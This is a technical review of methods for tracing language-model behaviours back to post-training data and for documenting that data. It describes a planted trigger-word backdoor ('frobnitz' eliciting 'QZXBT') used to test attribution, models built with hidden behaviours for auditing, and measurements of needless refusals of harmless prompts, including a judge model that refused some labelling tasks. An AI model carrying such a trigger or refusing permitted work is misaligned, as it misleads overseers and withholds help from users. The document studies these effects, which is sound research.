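Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested several gradient methods on a behaviour with a known cause. Nautiyal briefly fine-tuned a small Qwen model, then trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. During the first 200 of 1,000 steps, a random half of the answers could earn a bonus for containing the made-up word "QZXBT". The model learned to produce that word when a prompt contained another made-up word, "frobnitz".

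In earlier runs with a similar design, retraining without the rewarded answers lowered the rate of the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other answers changed nothing. The rewarded answers were therefore a cause of the behaviour, and a good method should find them. The training steps that the methods ranked highest contained four to five times as many rewarded answers as randomly chosen steps would. But ranking the steps by gradient size alone, which uses no information about the behaviour, did about as well.

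GRPO learns only from prompts whose answers received different rewards. The bonus created such differences, so steps with a bonus tended to have large gradients regardless of what the model was learning. Nautiyal's result covers only one small model and one artificial habit, but anyone who traces a behaviour with gradients should still compare the result with a ranking by gradient size.

### Susceptibilities and a retrained reward model

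To reweight the Skywork pairs, Wang and colleagues used a measure called susceptibility, which is closely related to influence functions but doesn't require $H$. They sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained reward model's weights, favouring versions that still fit the training data well. For a preference pair $z$ with loss $\ell_z$ and a benchmark loss $\phi$, the susceptibility is

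$$\chi_z(\phi) = -\text{Cov}(\phi,\ \ell_z - L),$$

where $L$ is the average training loss and the covariance is over the sampled versions. If the versions that do unusually well on pair $z$ also do well on the benchmark, the covariance is positive and $\chi_z$ is negative. Giving the pair more weight should then lower the benchmark loss.

The benchmark was RM-Bench, which compares correct and wrong answers in different styles. The correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted in Easy comparisons, the wrong answer is in Hard ones, and the styles match in Normal ones. The team computed three susceptibilities for each of 74,508 pairs. They set a target of higher loss on Easy and lower loss on Normal and Hard, then solved for the smallest change in the pairs' weights that should produce it. About 5% of the new weights were negative, and the team swapped the chosen and rejected answers in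 those pairs.

Estimating the susceptibilities for the 9-billion-parameter model took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, and each new target requires another full training run. Hard accuracy rose by an average of 14.2 points over five seeds, with a standard error of 1.2. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples. Accuracy on another benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell by 1.4 points. The same weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 points in a larger one, but by only 2.8 points in a Llama model.

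Retraining confirmed the combined effect of the weights but not the estimate for any single pair. The theory holds only for small changes in weight, and these were far larger, so the estimates gave a useful direction but not a reliable size. Neither benchmark is a fully independent check, because RM-Bench provided both the target and the main test, and the team consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the settings.

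The team could test one explanation directly, though. After reweighting, accuracy on safety-related prompts that deserve a reply fell by 44.1 points in the Easy comparisons. The team suspected 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. Reweighting had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. When the team set their weights back to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank to 13.3 points, and the gain on Hard comparisons remained. These pairs had taught the reward model to prefer helping over refusing needlessly, and a correction aimed mostly at length had weakened that preference.

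### Four models instead of two

Two properties can also vary together in an assistant's example answers, if the data set with more safety examples also has shorter answers. To separate their effects, a developer can train a model on each combination of the two properties. The invented numbers below show the share of harmless requests that each of four models refuses.

| | No safety examples | Safety examples |
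|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 10% | 16% |
| Short answers | 14% | 32% |

In this case, adding safety examples raises refusals by 6 points when answers are long and by 18 when they are short. The main effect of the safety examples is the average of the two, 12 points. Shortening the answers raises refusals by 4 points without safety examples and by 16 with them, so its main effect is 10 points. The interaction is the difference between 18 and 6, also 12 points, so the safety examples do more harm when answers are short.

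With $S = 1$ for safety examples and $B = 1$ for brief answers, the whole table fits in one formula:

$$\text{refusals} = 10 + 6S + 4B + 12SB.$$

Now suppose the developer had trained only two models, one on long answers without safety examples and one on short answers with them. Their refusal rates would differ by 22 points. Safety examples alone account for 6 of those points and short answers alone for 4, while the other 12 appear only when the two are combined. Someone who thought of the second data set as "the one with safety data" would attribute all 22 to the safety examples. Comparing a model trained on long answers with safety examples to one trained on short answers without them would mislead in the opposite direction. Their refusal rates are 16% and 14%, so neither property would seem to matter much.

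Training on only the two data sets with long answers would give a fair estimate of 6 points, but that estimate would be wrong for a developer who plans to release a model with short answers. The developer might also rule out length as a cause, even though shortening the answers would remove most of the benefit of having few refusals.

The four data sets also have to differ only in these two properties. Each ordinary answer and each refusal needs a long and a short version with the same content, or else the safety examples will change the average length. The data sets without safety examples should have neutral examples in their place, so that all four contain the same number of training examples.

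Differences between seeds limit what four models can prove. If runs on the same data vary with a standard deviation of $s$ points, and the developer trains $r$ models for each cell of the table, the standard errors are

$$\text{SE}_{\text{main}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{r}}, \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{interaction}} = \frac{2s}{\sqrt{r}}.$$

With $s = 4$ and one model per cell, the main effect of safety examples is 12 ± 4 points, which is fairly convincing. The interaction is 12 ± 8, which could easily be chance. Five models per cell, or 20 in all, would reduce the errors to 1.8 and 3.6. A developer with only four models wouldn't know $s$, and testing them on more prompts wouldn't help, because the variation comes from training.

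Real variation can be larger than this. Nautiyal's planted behaviour appeared in 100%, 40% and 70% of 20 test prompts in three runs that differed only in seed. The spread can also depend on the data. On the safety comparisons where accuracy fell by 44.1 points, the standard deviation between seeds was 1.1 points for Wang and colleagues' ordinary reward model and 8.9 for the reweighted one. A developer who measures the spread only for the original data may therefore be too confident about results from the changed version.

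### Patterns planted on purpose

Researchers who plant a pattern know that it is in the data, so they can concentrate on what it does. Shuieh and colleagues planted irrelevant features, such as needless dates, and patterns that restricted the data to a narrow range, for instance by making every correct answer "no answer". The table shows accuracy, averaged over their three sizes of Llama, with 10% and 90% of the data affected.

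| Planted pattern | SFT | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions: correct answer is always "no answer" | 46.5% to 10.8% | 30.7% to 20.0% | 30.9% to 28.4% |
| Passage questions: answer always lies late in the passage | 43.9% to 32.0% | 30.2% to 29.0% | 30.5% to 30.1% |
| Passage questions: correct answer contains a needless date | 39.9% to 42.3% | 30.4% to 31.7% | 31.1% to 30.2% |
| Arithmetic: correct answer is always between 1 and 5 | 53.8% to 64.3% | 80.0% to 75.1% | 78.7% to 77.9% |
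| Arithmetic: correct answer contains a set word | 55.1% to 56.7% | 80.2% to 80.7% | 77.5% to 78.1% |

The largest losses came from narrow data rather than added words. A model trained almost entirely on "no answer" is likely to give that reply, whereas adding a needless date leaves the rest of the answer intact. However, accuracy rose by 10 points after SFT on a narrow range of arithmetic answers, and nobody has explained why.

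SFT looks more sensitive to the planted patterns than DPO, but that may be because it trained for more passes and at a higher learning rate. In the listed settings, SFT made three passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.00002, while DPO made one pass at 0.000003. The 162 models also include only one run per setting, so differences of a point or two may come from the random seed. In two of the instruction-following tasks, most models scored close to zero at both levels, so accuracy had little room to fall.

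Preference pairs allow finer control, because the two answers can differ in a chosen way. Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, generated 48,000 prompts by combining 23 constraints. A program can check each constraint, so they could score answers without a judging model. They then varied the pairs and the difficulty of the prompts.

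In some pairs, both answers began with the same text. DPO's loss depends on the difference between the two answers' log-ratios. A shared beginning adds the same amount to both, so it cancels, and training acts only on the part where the answers differ. These pairs gave small but consistent improvements and made training more stable in difficult settings. Pairs with a large gap in quality generally worked better than those with a small gap, but a combination of both was often best. Prompts of moderate difficulty led to the best generalisation across tasks.

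Such experiments show what a known pattern can do to a model, but they can't establish that the same pattern caused a behaviour in a model trained on a real mixture, which contains thousands of other patterns.

### Changes that come with any training

Before looking for a cause, a developer should make sure that there is an effect to explain. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, asked whether post-training makes models doubt a claim more when the person posting it has a lower-status job. They showed models fact-checked claims under invented profiles and compared the probability of "false" for jobs such as line cook with that for jobs such as accountant. The job gap $g$ is the difference, in units where 0.01 is about 0.4 percentage points near a probability of 50%. The raw effect of post-training is

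$$\Delta = g_{\text{final}} - g_{\text{base}}.$$

Post-training also makes models better at separating true claims from false ones. It seems sensible to ask whether the job gap grew by more than this improvement, which is a factor $s$, by calculating

$$\Delta' = g_{\text{final}} - s\,g_{\text{base}} = \Delta - (s-1)\,g_{\text{base}}.$$

The last term creates an effect whenever the base model has a gap, even if training left the gap unchanged. For one 7-billion-parameter model, $s$ was about 2.5 and the rescaled change was +0.069, an apparent rise in suspicion. The raw change was only +0.011, and on new claims it was −0.007. Given $s$, the difference between the rescaled change and the +0.011 raw change corresponds to a base-model gap of about −0.04, so rescaling produced most of the effect. AlDahoul and Zaki recommend reporting the raw change first and using the rescaled change only as a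 check.

Raw changes can mislead too, because training shifts a model's reactions to details that have nothing to do with truth. Changing the favourite-colour emoji in a profile had an effect that moved by up to 0.029 during training, as much as the effect of the job. To allow for this drift, the team split the colours, star signs, seasons and pets in the profiles into arbitrary halves, 12 splits in all, and measured how much training changed each difference. They estimated the drift as

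$$\sigma_{\text{drift}}^2 = \max\!\big(0,\ \overline{\Delta_{\text{split}}^2} - \overline{\text{SE}_{\text{split}}^2}\big),$$

where the bars are averages over the splits, and counted a job effect only if

$$\Delta - 1.96\sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \sigma_{\text{drift}}^2} > 0.$$

Two models passed, Tülu 3 70B with +0.021 and OLMo 2 32B with +0.023. Both were trained with versions of the Tülu 3 recipe. Meta's own post-training of Tülu 3 70B's Llama base model gave −0.002, so the base model can't be the cause. The effect is under one percentage point, but in OLMo 2 it also appeared on two other sets of claims, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

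A broken test can also produce an apparent effect. The team checked that each model put enough probability on the words "true" and "false", could tell true claims from false ones, and doubted posters with a record of false posts. Five of the 11 models failed at least one check, although those models' results had looked plausible.

AlDahoul and Zaki found it harder to identify the responsible data than to confirm the effect. Checkpoints from each stage showed that OLMo 2's slight leniency towards lower-status posters turned into slight suspicion during supervised fine-tuning. They then searched the 866,138 conversations from that stage. Only 57 attributed a claim to someone with a lower-status job, compared with 809 for professional jobs, and no single source paired lower-status jobs with doubtful replies. They conclude that the cause is probably spread over many examples, but have not tested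 this by retraining with and without the most likely sources.

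## What to record

The searches, counts and retraining experiments in the last two sections depend on details that a developer has to save while building the data and training on it. Existing documentation standards cover some of these details, but they were designed mainly for a single data set that one group publishes and another reuses. A post-training mixture combines many such sets, and a developer can change its effect without changing any of the text.

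One test of a standard is whether it helps a reader tell if longer answers or added safety data caused a change in behaviour. A good record would show which of the two changed and by how much, and would contain enough detail for someone to set up the retraining needed to settle the cause.

### What existing documentation covers

The best-known format is the datasheet, from *Datasheets for Datasets* by Gebru and colleagues. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), in *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, list its topics as motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, distribution, maintenance, and legal and ethical considerations. The questions are open-ended, so one author might describe answer lengths under composition and safety examples under motivation, while another might complete the sheet without mentioning either. Winata and colleagues object that datasheets describe a data set without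 measuring its quality, and that users seldom consult them.

DataRubrics rates a data set on ten dimensions, including its sources, annotators, quality checks and novelty. Knowing whether people or models wrote the answers would help trace a habit in the trained model. But ratings for a whole data set don't show whether its chosen answers are longer than its rejected ones, so two versions with very different answer lengths could get the same ratings.

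Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing data sets, supported by Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS made Croissant's responsible-AI fields mandatory for data set submissions in 2026. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) counts 30 fields in version 1.1: ten basic ones, such as name, licence and language, and 20 responsible-AI fields, including how people collected, annotated and preprocessed the data. A program can compare two Croissant files field by field, so changes are easier to spot than in datasheets. However, a free-text preprocessing field may not mention a length filter. A Croissant file also describes a single data set and not its share of a developer's mixture, which could be 1% for one developer and 30% for another.

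Papers that introduce data sets also leave out the information for many fields. In 602 such papers, Arda and colleagues found information for an average of 19.2 of the 30 fields. More than 90% of the papers covered limitations and intended uses, but fewer than 25% gave the collection period. A language model extracted this information, and people checked it for only 102 of the papers. Those papers covered somewhat more fields than the rest.

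*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025), an audit presented in 2023, checked the download pages of 100 popular data sets on four sites. Very few pages had more than half of the information on the audit's checklist. Only 39% described sampling, cleaning or labelling, and none explained what happens to older versions. If a maintainer replaces a file without saying so, two developers who name the same data set may have trained on different text.

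*TEDI* (Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues, 2025) mentions increasingly strict legal requirements to publish summaries of training data in a set format. The EU's AI Act requires such summaries for general-purpose models, and the European Commission provides a template. A public summary of sources could reveal that a developer used a particular safety dataset, but it would need far more detail to show the lengths of chosen and rejected answers.

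TEDI is a set of 143 questions about the ethics and trustworthiness of data sets. Its scoring separates a plain "yes" from "yes with evidence or justification", a distinction that would also be useful for post-training data. Writing only "safety data included" would score a plain "yes", and adding counts and samples would raise the score.

### A record at three levels

The record in the table combines the details that mattered in the experiments so far. No published standard has this form, and nobody has tested whether it makes tracing faster or more accurate.

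| Level | What to save | What it helps to find |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Source, licence and language | A habit that comes from one source |
| Example | Author model, exact version and full system prompt | Traits of the author model |
| Example | Labeller, instructions and every vote | A preference of the people or model that judged |
| Example | Original text and each edit | A feature that rewriting added or removed |
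| Example | Tokens, list items, headings and citations | Copied length and format |
| Example | Tools offered, calls, outputs and the reason for any missing call | Invented or needlessly avoided tool calls |
| Slice | Purpose, selection rule and discarded examples | Effects of selection |
| Slice | Number and share of examples and of trained tokens | Changes in a slice's weight |
| Slice | Distributions of length and format, separately for chosen and rejected answers | Correlations with the label |
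| Slice | How often each prompt feature occurs with each answer feature | Cues |
| Run | Starting model, data version, order, passes and slice weights | Differences between runs on the same text |
| Run | Chat template, length limit and number of answers cut | Damaged examples |
| Run | Which tokens count in the loss | Training on the wrong text |
| Run | Learning rate, penalties, rewards and samples from reinforcement learning | Habits that appear only during training |

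The record for each training run should note whether an answer contains facts new to the model, because that depends on the starting model. The data version should include a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing a single character changes the hash.

The author model's instructions belong in the record along with its name. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) had one Qwen model answer each prompt three times, under instructions to be direct, cautious or extremely strict, and then made preference pairs from the answers. In 346 of the 465 pairs they trained on, the rejected answer was written under the strict instruction. Any phrase or layout that this instruction encouraged would therefore tend to distinguish the rejected answer from the chosen one. A record that named only the author model would list Qwen for both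 answers and omit the difference in instructions.

The generated text needs to be saved along with the settings, because the settings may not reproduce it. Lyu and Rahmani fixed the random seed for every answer, but on their hardware the same seed doesn't reliably produce the same answer, so the stored answers are the only exact record of what the Qwen model wrote.

### A filled-in example

Suppose a developer fine-tunes an assistant on 98,000 ordinary answers and 2,000 refusals. After the developer updates the data, the assistant declines more harmless questions. The table shows part of an invented record for the two versions.

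| Level | Field | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example: the sleep question | Edits to the answer | None | Shortened by a model |
| Example: the sleep question | Length in tokens | 340 | 190 |
| Slice: ordinary answers | Average length in tokens | 300 | 180 |
| Slice: refusals | Number of examples | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Slice: refusals | Average length in tokens | 60 | 60 |
| Slice: refusals | Share of examples | 2% | 2% |
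| Slice: refusals | Share of trained tokens | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Run | How the loss is averaged | Over tokens | Over tokens |
| Run | Template, order and number of steps | Same | Same |

When a model shortens the ordinary answers in a dataset, refusals make up a larger share of the training tokens, even if nobody adds safety examples. If the assistant trained on that data refuses more, it may be because it has learned to be brief, because refusals carry more weight in training, or because the model that shortened the answers also made them more cautious.

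The developer can also use the record to set up an experiment that keeps the short answers and multiplies the loss on refusals by 0.6, which restores their original share of the trained tokens. If the assistant still declines as many harmless questions, the extra weight probably wasn't the cause. To test whether caution in the shortened answers is the cause, the developer could have a different model shorten the originals and train again.

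A reader who had only a datasheet with the number of safety examples might have concluded that safety training was unrelated to the change.

### Errors that appear only in the training run

Training data can look normal to a reader and still teach the wrong thing, because software decides which part of each conversation the model learns to write. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *AuditBench* while building 56 models with hidden behaviours for testing auditing methods. They scanned 11,060 transcripts of investigations for behaviours they hadn't planted. In 20.3% of them, a model finished its answer and then wrote the user's reply. Nearly all of these transcripts came from models trained with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from separate good and bad examples.

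The team found the cause in the KTO data. On average, 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's turn where the assistant's answer should have been. All of these turns were among the chosen texts, so training rewarded the models for writing as the user.

The team corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. For the worst model, the share of answers flagged as containing an invented user turn fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms. This is strong evidence that the uncorrected data caused the fault.

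The user turns were ordinary conversation, so reading them might not have revealed the mistake. Counting the targets by author would have revealed it, because every target in data meant to train an assistant should be an assistant's turn.

Lyu and Rahmani caught a different error before it affected their results. A chat template is the code that turns a conversation into one string of text and marks where each turn begins. When written reasoning is off, the template for their model, Gemma 4 12B, adds an empty reasoning block before a new answer but not in a finished conversation. The training library would then have cut the first tokens of every answer, presumably because it skips as many tokens as the prompt contains. Lyu and Rahmani changed the template and checked that each training example began with its prompt and that every answer was complete.

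Nobody trained a model with the mismatch, so its effect is unknown. It could have mattered a lot for refusals, because the first few words often determine whether a model refuses. A developer could find both kinds of error by running a few examples through the actual training software and printing only the tokens that count in the loss.

Length limits need similar attention. If the software cuts a long example answer short, it removes the end marker, so the model isn't trained to stop there. Discarding such answers instead can change the balance of the data. Lyu and Rahmani discarded 123 of 9,060 answers because they reached the 1,024-token limit. Sixty came from the direct instruction and 24 from the strict one. That difference is tiny in a set of that size, but a tighter limit could remove many helpful answers while keeping nearly all the refusals.

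### Reporting each language separately

A total for a multilingual data set can hide large differences between its languages. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, examined safety resources in Hausa, Swahili and French. They filled in 31 fields for each language in each resource, which produced 25 language slices from 21 resources. The fields cover where the text came from, whether a native speaker reviewed it, and how well annotators agreed in that language.

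UbuntuGuard used the same pipeline to translate policy material into Swahili and Hausa. The Swahili translations scored 93.3 for quality, but the Hausa translations scored 66.4, below UbuntuGuard's minimum. A single average for the two languages would have hidden the low Hausa score.

A developer can't estimate the quality of a dataset's slice in one language from how common that language is online. In AfriHate, a collection of labelled tweets, annotators agreed more closely on the Hausa tweets (0.75) than on the Swahili ones (0.55), although Hausa has fewer resources. On this scale, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

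Reported sizes can also be misleading. The TukaBench paper describes 986 Hausa prompts, but the public release has 300. A Swahili collection of 101,014 labelled items consists of material from three other collections in the audit, so adding all four sizes would count the same tweets twice. Onuoha and colleagues also found no self-harm or sexual-content data originally written in Hausa or Swahili.

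One person assigned the ratings for each slice, and many of the resources are for testing models or detecting abuse, not for post-training. The case for separate records still applies to training data. If a mixture's Hausa refusals are all poor translations from English, a model may learn to associate refusing with clumsy Hausa. A developer who knew only that the mixture had safety data in 14 languages would have no reason to look for this problem.

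### Recording the reasons behind a safety label

A judging model that labels safety pairs usually leaves only its verdict and perhaps a short explanation. Lyu and Rahmani developed a method called Symbolic Preference Labeling to save the intermediate decisions too. It works in four steps:

1. Llama 3.3 70B reads the prompt alone and assigns it one of ten topics. It also decides whether the prompt has an educational, historical or fictional purpose and whether it asks for a method or for ordered steps. These decisions apply to every answer to that prompt.
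2. For each answer, Llama decides whether it is mainly a refusal and whether it contains useful information, warnings or sources of help.
3. Eight handwritten rules turn these decisions into a verdict. From best to worst, the verdicts are helpful compliance (4), justified refusal (3), partial compliance (2), unjustified refusal (1) and harmful compliance (0).
4. The answer with the better verdict becomes the chosen one. A tie, or an answer that no rule covers, produces no label.

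Anyone with the stored decisions and the rules can recompute a label without running Llama again. Lyu and Rahmani reproduced all 465 of their labels this way. They also used a logic solver to confirm that no two rules can give conflicting verdicts on the same decisions.

A reproducible label may still be wrong, because recomputing it repeats any error in how Llama classified the request. Suppose a student asks, for a class, why some chemical reactions are dangerous. If Llama correctly classifies the request as educational and not as a request for instructions, an explanation counts as helpful compliance and a refusal as unjustified, so the explanation wins by 4 to 1. If Llama wrongly classifies it as a request for ordered steps, the same explanation counts as harmful compliance and the refusal as justified, so the refusal wins by 3 to 0.

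Llama often made this mistake. Six people answered the same questions as Llama about 200 prompts. Llama's reported scores imply that it found a request for ordered steps in 73 of the prompts that could be compared. The most common human answer agreed in only 30 of those. Some of these errors wouldn't affect a label, because the rules treat a request for a method the same way as a request for steps, and Llama recognised requests for a method 94% of the time. Nobody compared the finished labels with human judgements, so the share of wrong labels is unknown.

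The rules can also mislabel an answer when every decision is correct. For example, if someone asks for a method on a sensitive topic, the rules classify any informative answer that isn't a refusal as harmful compliance, even if it offers a safe alternative.

On eight of the 200 prompts, Llama refused or wrote a supportive message instead of making the required decisions. All eight were among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm, so its success rate was 64% on that group and 96% overall. It succeeded on all 19 harmless prompts about self-harm. Dropping the failures would reduce harmful prompts from 54% to 42% of the self-harm data, a change that the overall success rate would not reveal. Lyu and Rahmani's own training data didn't have this problem because Llama handled every prompt.

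Gemma 4 12B models trained with DPO on the 465 pairs, using five random seeds, refused 40.8% of 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and 85.0% of 655 toxic prompts. The main evaluation didn't compare these rates with another model's, so it doesn't show whether the labels helped.

A second experiment used 443 of the pairs and compared the rule-based labels with those from the same Llama model acting as an ordinary judge. The judge chose the opposite answer in 93 pairs. The model trained on the rule-based labels refused 40.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 45.6% for the model trained on the judge's labels. Both refused about 85% of toxic prompts. This is encouraging, but the pairs were selected for the rule-based method. More than two-thirds of the answers to harmless prompts also reached the 200-token limit, so fewer refusals may not mean more useful answers.

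### Cost, automatic tags, privacy and trade secrets

Documentation takes time. Arda and colleagues report that Hugging Face has more than 500,000 public data sets. They also report that 16% of authors in a 2025 NeurIPS survey had trouble with their submissions, mainly with hosting the data and producing Croissant files. Writing a record for every example in a mixture of a million seems likely to be much more work.

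Much of this information is easy to record, because a program can count tokens and headings, and the training software already has the run's settings. Developers with little time should first save what nobody can reconstruct later, including which models wrote the data, the instructions those models received, individual votes, selection rules, discarded examples and the chat template. They can count list items later, since the text will still be there. Saving every sample from reinforcement learning takes more resources, so they might have to save a random subset.

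Judgements about content take more effort, and a language model makes errors when it does the judging. When Arda and colleagues had a model fill in Croissant fields from papers, people rated 16.6% of its entries as partly or entirely wrong. Splitting the work among several model calls gave worse results than having the model read the whole paper at once. The task was also hard for people, who agreed much less about how authors had preprocessed their data than about simpler fields.

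Automatic tags are therefore most useful as a first pass. A developer should keep the tagging model's version, prompt and raw output, and record failures instead of filling in a default tag. People can then check a sample from each slice, because overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy on a group like the self-harm prompts. Checking a model's tags with the same model is also risky. Lyu and Rahmani warn that their rules and their judge may agree partly because both rely on the same Llama model.

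Privacy is a stronger objection, since training data may contain users' conversations and the record may identify annotators. Hutiri and colleagues examined the documentation of 114 data sets that include human voices and found that only a few addressed consent and privacy. Onuoha and colleagues add that some creators leave out agreement figures to spare annotators repeated exposure to abuse. A developer can replace names with codes, limit access and delete text that users haven't agreed to share. Publishing only totals offers less protection when a slice has two annotators or a handful of users. But nobody can measure a new feature in deleted text, so some causes will become impossible to trace.

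Companies may also decline to publish the whole record because they regard their mixtures and author instructions as trade secrets, but they can still keep one. OpenAI could trace ChatGPT's goblins because it had its own rewards and training data to examine. A company could publish lengths, shares and counts for each slice and let outside auditors inspect the rest under confidentiality agreements. It could also publish a hash of each data file so an auditor can later confirm that the file is the one the company trained on.

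Other researchers still couldn't retrain the model or look for causes the auditors had missed, just as they can't now trace Claude Haiku 4.5's arithmetic error to its training data.
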